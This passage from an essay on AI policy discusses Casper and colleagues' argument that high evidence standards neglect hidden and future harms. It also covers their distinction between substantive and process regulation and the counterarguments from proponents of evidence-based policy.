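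Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this kind of neglect is a danger in AI regulation, and they give social bias in language models as an example. Developers can fairly easily spot a model making openly harmful statements about a group and train it not to. The same model may still associate different groups with different ideas in subtler ways that take more work to detect.

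They also argue that a high standard of evidence leads people to neglect harms that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Like the Nimrod's flying record, this was weak evidence of safety, because nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28% at 95% confidence.

People who call for evidence-based policy also have a serious argument. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others say that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They also quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who demanded empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe future risks from AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of disaster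 from very advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them.

Without some standard of evidence, regulators would have no good way to choose among the many harms that people can imagine. Suppose only one in 20 proposed risks is real, and a study detects 80% of the real risks but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. More than half of the positive results would then be false alarms, so a regulator who banned products after a single positive study would be wrong more often than right. One who banned them without waiting for a study would be wrong 95% of the time.

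Casper and colleagues answer much of this objection by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a good reason to introduce process rules, which can produce the missing evidence.

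They list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting and regular reports on how systems behave after release. By their count in February 2025, the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions that fully required these regular reports, and none fully required independent risk assessments.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. According to Casper and colleagues, the article by Bommasani and others also calls for incident reporting and monitoring, but doesn't say what part regulators should play. So the main dispute is whether governments should make companies produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose, which readers should know but which doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

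The case for requiring companies to record dangers is that they have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help the other side in court. If companies follow such advice, a regulator who waits for evidence before requiring documentation may wait a long time.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of one process rule, registering large models with the government, "practically negligible", but they don't estimate the costs of any of the 15 measures. They may also be too confident that process rules will produce useful evidence. New York City's hiring law is largely a process rule, but most of the employers researchers checked had published no audit.
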